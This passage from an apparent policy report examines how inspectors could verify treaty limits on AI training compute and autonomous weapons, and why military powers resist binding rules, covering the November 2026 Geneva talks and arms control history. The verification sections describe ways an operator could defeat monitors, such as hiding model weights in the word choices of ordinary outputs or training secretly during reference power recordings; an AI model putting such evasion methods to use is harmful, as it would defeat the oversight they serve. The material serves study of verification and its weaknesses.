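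To look for undeclared work, inspectors would use compute accounting, comparing the work the chips could have done with what their owner declared. Over 90 days, a data centre with 2,000 chips can provide 180,000 chip-days of work. If the declared jobs account for 170,000, inspectors have to find out whether the chips spent the other 10,000 idle, under repair or training something secret.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Any one layer, if complete, could cover all four claims, so inspectors with several would have backups.

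| Layer | What it could detect | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Exploit a flaw in the chip | Basic versions on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data traffic that the declared work does not explain | Hide data in ordinary traffic or use a secret connection | Designs and early pilots |
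| Analogue sensors | Unexplained power use or disguised training | Make forbidden work resemble permitted work | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that an employee knows about | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Coach employees to lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Secrecy and counterintelligence | Already in use, with uncertain results |

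### Security features inside chips

Many chips have secure boot, a feature that lets them start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model confidentially.

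A chip could also be designed to stop working unless its owner regularly renews a licence. Hidden chips would eventually stop working, but whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's computers. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

Features built into chips could give inspectors the most detailed view of what a chip has done, but the inspected state owns the chips and may control the company that made them. Researchers have often found ways around such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that several of the tools treaty proposals rely on, including meters built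 into chips, "do not yet exist at governance grade".

### Network taps

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies or records what passes through. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the data going in and out and sends inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data for a secure facility to check, much as a treaty organisation could request recordings of an attack.

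The design avoids the common problem that neither side wants to trust a chip the other might have tampered with. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends but cannot change it.

The tap's main weakness is that an operator could hide data in an AI model's ordinary answers. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly in their choice of words, and the operator could use these differences as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about a tenth of a bit. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the model's answers were exactly reproducible, inspectors could detect the code by rerunning the work. The tap also doesn't directly stop secret work inside the building, only the removal of its results,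 and it is useless if the operator has an untapped connection.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler limit on the network. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the large updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

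The tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed had not been built by June 2026, though they expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo, a hardware company, describes two related projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team decides how to test the checks, tries to defeat them, and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but the field most needs tests by people trying to cheat. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding physical monitoring of the building and wiping the chips' memory.

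### Analogue sensors

An analogue sensor measures something physical, such as a chip's electricity use or heat. The operator controls the software on the chip but cannot easily fake the current in a cable that inspectors have clamped a probe around. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this kind of measurement on one H200 chip. Their program used five-second recordings to tell, with 97% accuracy, whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Training is recognisable partly because the chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the model's weights.

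They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise adjusted only a small part of the model and mixed this training with normal answers. The program caught it 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A second test that looked for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises they tried also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the chip's electricity use during its declared work, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever later use looks different. In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

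However, an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recording can prevent the monitor from detecting hidden training. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference recordings, the monitor missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and occasionally run training themselves to check that the monitor detects it. They would also need to record every kind of work the operator declares, and a busy data centre could have many.

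Electricity use is a poor guide to how much work a chip has done, because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what an operator could hide:

hidden operations ≤ (*D* × (*b* − *a*) + *u*) ÷ *c*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* are the least and most energy each could plausibly have used, *u* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *c* is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. If the declared work could have used anything from 100 to 120 units of energy, for example, an operator could do it with 100 and use the other 20 for hidden work. The chips must also have enough time left to do the hidden work.

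In tests on Nvidia's older A100 chips, an operator monitored only by a power meter could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. With much tighter restrictions, including rerunning the declared work, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9%. A power meter is therefore much more useful when combined with other checks.

The same researchers modelled a whole data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's electricity use follows a regular rhythm. They concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect such training and that hiding it would be expensive. This was a simulation, and the experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp each used a single chip, so nobody has yet shown that these methods work across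 a large data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Building a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person. Employees who wanted to report a violation would then not have to risk making the first contact themselves. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers.

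Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's permission, though a third country may have no way to confirm what they report.

These methods need little new technology. They would make the technical layers harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or building a secret connection also takes people. But it is hard to say how well they would work. A state could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watch them closely. The number of people needed may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

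### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect most such sites if nobody has tried to hide them. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for a 1,000-chip site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If a state is actively hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

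Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside a registered facility. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. They would use it day and night, while most businesses use much less when closed. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. To find cannabis growers who were stealing power, the power company in British Columbia compared the electricity it sent out with what its meters recorded. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts and that there were about 4,000 at the peak. The company cut the theft by more than 80%.

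A developer could instead put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors would then have to visit possible sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding one site in a hidden network would take roughly as many visits as the US workplace safety agency makes, about 30,000 a year.

Parshall's method works best for a government searching its own territory. Inspectors searching a rival country would have to rely on records from power companies that its government may control, and the analysis leaves out sites with their own generators, which many military bases have. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking known data centres, treats hidden ones as out of scope and calls the solutions "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". If about a million chips are unaccounted for, they could fill 500 data centres of 2,000 chips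 each.

### How little computing a weapon needs

All these methods work best on very large projects, but a program that recognises trucks in drone video is a very small one. The difference is easy to estimate with some assumed figures. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that developers get 40% of that in practice. The total for a training run is then:

operations = number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × seconds

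| | Large general-purpose model | Narrow military model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 8 |
| Training time | 90 days | 3 days |
| Total operations | about 6 × 10²⁴ | about 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Power, with cooling | about 3.2 megawatts | about 13 kilowatts |
| Under MIRI's draft treaty | Forbidden | Allowed without supervision |

The large run takes 7,500 times as much computing as the small one. Real models vary a lot, but even if the narrow model needed ten times as many operations as assumed, it would still be below 10²², the draft treaty's threshold for supervision. That threshold is also the lowest in the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, so an army could train the narrow model openly without breaking any of their limits.

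The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 unregistered chips, which could train a model like this in a day and a half. Those chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the treaty would ban a training run. The 16-chip limit would therefore seriously hinder someone building a frontier model but barely hinder someone building targeting software. The same is true of limiting connection speeds between groups of 128 chips, since one group could train the narrow model in less than five hours.

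Such small projects would be very hard to detect, even if states agreed to ban them. If an army secretly trained the narrow model in the 2,000-chip data centre, a power meter could easily miss it. Even the 5.9% margin that Kimpson and colleagues achieved under the tightest restrictions would leave room for about 10²² hidden operations a day, enough for a dozen such models. Checks on network traffic would do somewhat better. If the small job accounted for one in 7,500 of the records, 3,000 random checks would have about a 33% chance of finding it, and about 22,500 checks would raise this to 95%. But the army could avoid both kinds of monitoring by using a single server somewhere else. Parshall's search for a hidden network gets easier as the number of sites grows, so a single site would be harder to find.

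An army may need even less computing than these figures suggest, because adapting a public model, as Ukrainian developers have done, usually takes much less than training one from scratch.

### Which military uses could inspectors check?

Inspectors would have the best chance of checking whether a state was training a new frontier model for military use. Baker and colleagues say their scheme could cover limits on such models. States might, for example, restrict the use of weapons data in training. Inspectors could test the declared training data on a trusted computer and use compute accounting to look for a second, secret training run. But Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

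Checking how an army uses a frontier model after training would be harder. If a whole army used a model as US officers have used Claude within Maven, it might need thousands of chips and so come within the scheme, but one headquarters would need far fewer. Analogue sensors could miss a deployment that small because it could fall within their margin of error, and too few people would know about it for whistleblowers and interviews to be reliable. Chip features and network taps might still work if the developer encrypted the model so that only monitored chips could run it.

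That protection would not last if a similar open-weight model became available, because the army could run it on chips outside the scheme. Open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills, and they might not be much further behind in military planning.

A system that directs hundreds of drones from a data centre might also use enough computing power for inspectors to notice. They could find out which model was running and perhaps confirm what data it sent out. But this would not show whether an officer had judged each target or approved the whole list at once, so inspectors would still need recordings from the operators' consoles.

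Monitoring chips and data centres would reach almost none of the software on board a weapon, including terminal guidance and the search function of a loitering drone. A developer can train such software on a handful of chips. Once installed, it needs no data centre because it runs on small onboard computers, not the data-centre chips that inspectors would track.

States could try to monitor these computers too, but the same kinds of chips are in security cameras, delivery robots and gaming PCs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring small-scale computing could intrude on people's own devices.

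## Why do military powers resist binding limits?

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons, but several states that build these weapons refuse to make the rules legally binding. One reason is that inspectors would struggle to check compliance, and a state that expects its rival to cheat has less reason to obey. Another is that armies expect autonomy to help them win wars.

### What armies gain from autonomy

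Speed matters most in defence. A ship's crew may have ten seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is why many proposed rules allow automatic guns. Speed matters less against a truck, which covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at 60 kilometres an hour, because a drone can follow it while an officer studies the picture. But drones increasingly hunt other drones, and a pause of a few seconds can let those targets escape.

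Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy in attack. If a drone must break off whenever it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it with a radio transmitter. Some short-range drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot has already marked. Neither helps much when a drone has to find a moving truck 200 kilometres behind the front. A cable won't reach that far, and the pilot may lose contact long before the truck comes into view. An army that banned autonomous target selection would have to give up some of these attacks or find a link that the enemy can't jam.

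Trained operators are also scarce, and an FPV drone normally needs its own pilot. But software can replace many pilots without choosing the targets. If 200 drones fly themselves and each finds a possible target every five minutes, they find 2,400 an hour. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each can judge 180 an hour, so 14 officers could approve or reject them all. If each decision took a full minute, the army would need 40 officers, still far fewer than 200 pilots. The shortage is therefore a good reason to let drones fly and search by themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them attack without approval.

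### New commands for uncrewed weapons

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the services, either in one region or for one kind of mission.

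*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. The target date for directing the services on career fields for robotics is 4 December. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

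The Pentagon issued the memo nine days after the Geneva conference ended. The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission requires. The mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons. Remotely operated drones could do much of this. But a four-star headquarters whose officers build their careers on autonomy would probably oppose a treaty that restricted it.

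Russia formed a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2025, a year after Ukraine did. The drone wreck in Zaporizhzhia suggests that some Russian drones can already choose their final target. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. The parade did not show whether a person would choose the targets.

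Each government's military AI programme gives the others a reason to continue theirs. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), a report from the Geneva talks, observes that no country wants to come second in this race.

### When does cheating pay?

Two rivals might both be better off if neither used autonomous weapons. Each may still build them, because the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty can solve it only if each state expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. In its simplest form, the condition is:

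chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose an army secretly lets its drones choose their own targets in one attack out of every thousand, only against valuable targets in heavily jammed areas. Say its government values the advantage at 20 points and would lose 50 if inspectors caught the violation. If a treaty organisation audits 300 randomly chosen attacks, it has about a 26% chance of finding a violation. The expected penalty is 0.26 × 50 = 13 points, which is less than the advantage, so the army gains by cheating. With 1,000 audits, the chance rises to 63% and the expected penalty to 31.5 points, which should deter the army.

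But this only works if detection comes in time. Suppose the treaty organisation receives the recordings a year later, after the illegal attacks have helped the army win the war. Other states may hesitate to punish the winner, and the penalty might fall to 15 points. Even certain detection would then fail to deter cheating, because the penalty would be smaller than the 20-point gain.

The most powerful states would be the hardest to punish for breaking a treaty. The United States, Russia and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so the main penalty for them might be that their rivals stop obeying the treaty too.

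Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse this kind of bargain with a formal model. One state may secretly build a new weapon while another watches for signs of it. In each period, the secret programme costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding. If it doesn't succeed, the other state still notices it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if:

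(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is also the most the first state could be rewarded for complying. *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if the agreement collapsed and it had no weapon. With *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, if the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other state needs only an 11% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 30%, the other state needs a 71% chance of noticing it.

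Faster cheating therefore requires much closer monitoring. This is a problem for limits on autonomy, because an army that already has suitable drones may only need to delete an approval step to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone finds out once the new weapon works, which might not be true of autonomous drones.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The state would let inspectors see enough to reassure its rival. But inspectors also learn other things. They may find out where a base is weak, for example, which their government could use in an attack.

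An agreement must let one side see enough to detect cheating without exposing so much that the inspected side is no longer safe. If reassuring the first side takes more openness than the inspected side can safely allow, no agreement will work.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction made other governments suspect that Iraq still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. The same problem can arise between states that are not enemies. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing its weaknesses.

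The recordings in Gubrud and Altmann's glass-box scheme carry a similar risk. Handing them over late protects an honest army's secrets, but a longer delay gives a cheating army more time to benefit from its violations.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies on two measures to explain why some are harder to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

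States have often managed to limit a technology that has only one of these problems. Civilian and military nuclear programmes use much of the same equipment, but inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so governments could accept inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, space technology and, since 2006, drones in it. The only arms control agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to end up there too.

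Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they own. A rule that a person must choose each target is one such limit, and the glass-box scheme would check how armies carry out attacks. But under limits on use, other states can respond only after an illegal attack. This may be tolerable if the attack hits a single truck, but not if it destroys a rival's nuclear bombers.

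These obstacles may also ease as politics changes. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible because they leave rivals less certain about each other.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. Their task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Shortly before the talks ended, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the states would agree. The talks finished in the early hours of 5 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report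 as significantly watered down.

Support for negotiations was nevertheless growing. In September 2025, 42 members of the CCW said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By August 2026, there were 66, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline was also approaching.

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute was about observers' rights. Russia had similarly held up the rules of procedure in 2023, using up more than a day of the yearly meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

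Midway through the week, the campaign announced its latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Jurist's wording could include governments that would join the talks without promising to accept the result.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed from day to day. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and many of the changes happened in private.

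| When | What the text proposed | What the change meant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the negotiations and the treaty were in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
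| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its legal force was left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | No "negotiate", prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to any negotiations. That would explain why Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" at 2:00, when the text no longer promised a binding treaty.

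The conference accepted the last version before dawn on 21 November. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They must decide by consensus, so any member can block the result again.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". He is partly right, because the experts previously had to agree only on elements of an instrument and are now supposed to write a whole one. But neither mandate settles whether the instrument would be legally binding. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a treaty could also leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere.

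Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling but said US delegates were looking for a compromise. Løvold writes that both countries weakened the text. The two accounts are compatible. Russia had already done the blocking, and the final text gave the United States much of what it wanted, since it had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

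### What the main states want

The **United States** prefers voluntary rules. In 2025 it described human judgment and control as useful guidance for obeying the law, but not as an existing legal requirement, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). This position predates the Trump administration. At the CCW's previous review conference, in 2021, the United States and Russia both rejected a binding agreement and favoured a code of conduct, according to Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The United States later became more hostile to the wider UN process. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but in December 2025 it voted against the next one, which called for work "with a view to future negotiations" and passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

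**Russia**, which also voted against the 2025 resolution, says existing law covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper for the Geneva talks, cited by Jurist, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with the defence interests of states. It also defends the consensus rule, which gives it a veto.

**China's** position is harder to classify. It abstained in December 2025, but the Guardian listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Its definition of an autonomous weapon may explain how it can do both. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China defined it as a lethal weapon that works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately and learns on its own in ways people may not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little.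 It would not cover the loitering drone that searches a marked road for trucks, as long as the crew could call it off.

**Ukraine** depends on drones with terminal guidance, yet the Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. In 2025 it co-sponsored a separate UN resolution on military AI. A protocol that let a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot had chosen would allow much of what Ukraine does now, but Ukraine would find a stricter one far harder to accept during the war.

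Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand jointly called for a binding treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. Brazil's delegate told the conference armies were already using these weapons and states were "late in developing these norms". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, said states can negotiate one in 15 months. In a 2025 statement, Switzerland had called the experts' draft "an appropriate basis for negotiations".

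Several US allies take a middle position. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted a new binding law and wanted a voluntary agreement. But France and Germany were among the 42 states that said in a 2025 joint statement that they were ready to negotiate. The statement left open whether the result should be binding, so France and Germany could sign it without changing their position.

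The dispute is also about definitions. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to remove it, because an army could otherwise claim that a weapon designed to destroy vehicles was outside the rules, even if it killed the people inside.

### Is existing law enough?

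Opponents of a treaty start from the principle, accepted by every state in the Geneva talks, that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. An officer who sent a drone into a town to attack anything that moved would already be breaking that law. General duties, such as sparing civilians, also have the advantage of not going out of date when the technology changes.

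States disagree about what these duties require. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say the law already implies human control and judgment, while the United States says it does not. Governments relying on the same law therefore give a commander different answers about how much a person must decide before an autonomous attack.

This disagreement matters because circumstances can change between launch and strike. The law requires a commander to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military advantage. But ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The officer who sends the loitering drone might have checked the road at noon and found only military traffic, but by the time the drone finds a truck, a bus may have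 stopped beside it.

Defenders of existing law can answer that the officer must then choose a smaller area or a shorter time, and a careful officer would. But the law sets no limit in minutes or kilometres, so one army might allow ten minutes and another three hours, and both could claim to be obeying it. A treaty could set such limits or at least require each army to publish its own.

Responsibility can also be hard to prove. Both sides agree that people remain responsible for what a weapon does. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR, "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." But a prosecutor usually has to show what the commander knew or intended. If software that had worked well for months mistook an ambulance for an army truck, the commander could plausibly say that nobody had expected it.

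The CCW is evidence that general law is not always enough. It has five protocols on particular kinds of weapons, and both Russia and the United States belong to it. They have therefore accepted that some weapons need their own rules, even if they don't think autonomous weapons do.

A treaty would not solve every problem its supporters raise. An army that ignores its present duties might ignore new ones too. In the Minab school strike, US forces already had a duty to take precautions, but the outdated entry still reached the people who prepared the coordinates. New rules would help most where an army wants to obey the law but has too much freedom to decide what it requires.

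Hinds considers it wrong in principle for an algorithm to decide who lives and dies, so better law or technology would not remove her objection. That view gives a reason to ban autonomous weapons even if they turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, but someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would want to see the error rates first.

### Resistance to voluntary rules

Some military powers have not accepted even promises that nobody inspects, which suggests that the difficulty of inspection is not the main obstacle. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The summit's declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command and thorough testing, but it had no legal force. The United States and China did not sign it, and Reuters reported that only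 35 of the 85 countries attending did.

The United States used to be more willing to make such promises. In 2023 it launched its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But in December 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the UN resolution on military AI that Ukraine co-sponsored. The resolution's main practical step was three days of informal talks, which would not have required either country to reveal or give up anything.

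Governments may fear that voluntary promises will gradually become binding, or that critics will use them to embarrass an army after a mistake. The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against it in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of US administration and rising international tension probably help explain the switch. The difficulty of inspecting drones probably doesn't explain it, since that was about the same in both years.

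## What does the record of arms control suggest?

Rival governments have limited weapons by agreement for more than 200 years, often with little trust and sometimes with no way to check each other. Past agreements give some idea of which limits last and what happens when inspectors cannot see a violation.

### 128 agreements and how states checked them

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817. It held 129 by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Arms Control Tool* (2026). In April about 60 specialists and students spent two days working with the data. One team, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

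- **Verified compliance:** an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, has a right of access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** a state can raise a concern, but no binding procedure follows.
- **No oversight.**

The lowest level was the most common, with nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019.

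Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspections only when they trust each other at a moment of great shared danger. The dates fit this explanation, but a count by decade cannot distinguish it from others. For example, the collapse of the Soviet Union left huge arsenals to dismantle and a weakened Russia that wanted Western help.

The categories are also less precise than they appear. Wan and colleagues list two agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, but the inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty came from the rival state, and in the 1970s Washington and Moscow checked their first limits on long-range missiles mainly with their own satellites. In one heading, Wan and colleagues also present 40% of agreements as 40% of "all regulated weapons". The data cannot support this, because one agreement may cover a single lake and another a whole class of weapons.

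More importantly, the count covers what states wrote into agreements, not whether they complied. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, provided for no inspectors and is still in force. Each side could see the other's ships from the shore, but no one can see a drone's settings from a distance.

The count also leaves out agreements that states never reached. Governments tend to sign limits that they can check or that restrict weapons they would hardly miss, so the database probably makes arms control look easier than it is. But even without new agreements, inspections can continue under old ones. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, still work under a treaty from 1993.

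### Lasers, germs, gas and mines

Individual bans give a better idea of why states obey or cheat.

| Ban | What it covers | How anyone checks | Have states obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | No inspections | Apparently, with no confirmed use in war |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Developing, making and storing them | No inspections, only voluntary reports | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for two decades |
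| Chemical weapons (1993) | Making, storing and using them | Declarations and international inspectors | Mostly, but Syria kept using them |
| Landmines (1997) | Mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them | Members' yearly reports and campaigners' research | Most members have, but several left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Weapons that scatter many small bombs | The same | Members largely have; Russia and Ukraine never joined and use them |

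The ban on **blinding lasers** is a protocol to the CCW. Campaigners like this precedent because states banned the weapon before any army relied on it. A Chinese state company was offering a portable blinding laser for export in 1995, and the US Army had been developing a laser that could damage eyes. But the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their laser range finders, and they may still aim lasers at an enemy's cameras and sights, even if this accidentally blinds someone. They gave up little because they had many other ways to stop a soldier. This may explain their good record of compliance better than the protocol does.

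A ban without inspections can fail when a government still wants the weapon. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty on **biological weapons**, which has no inspections, and then expanded its own programme. Its Biopreparat organisation employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

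States later spent years negotiating inspections for the biological treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. Inspections for autonomous weapons would raise the same problem. The treaty still has some effect, because no government today admits to having biological weapons, and an army can hardly train its troops to use weapons it denies having.

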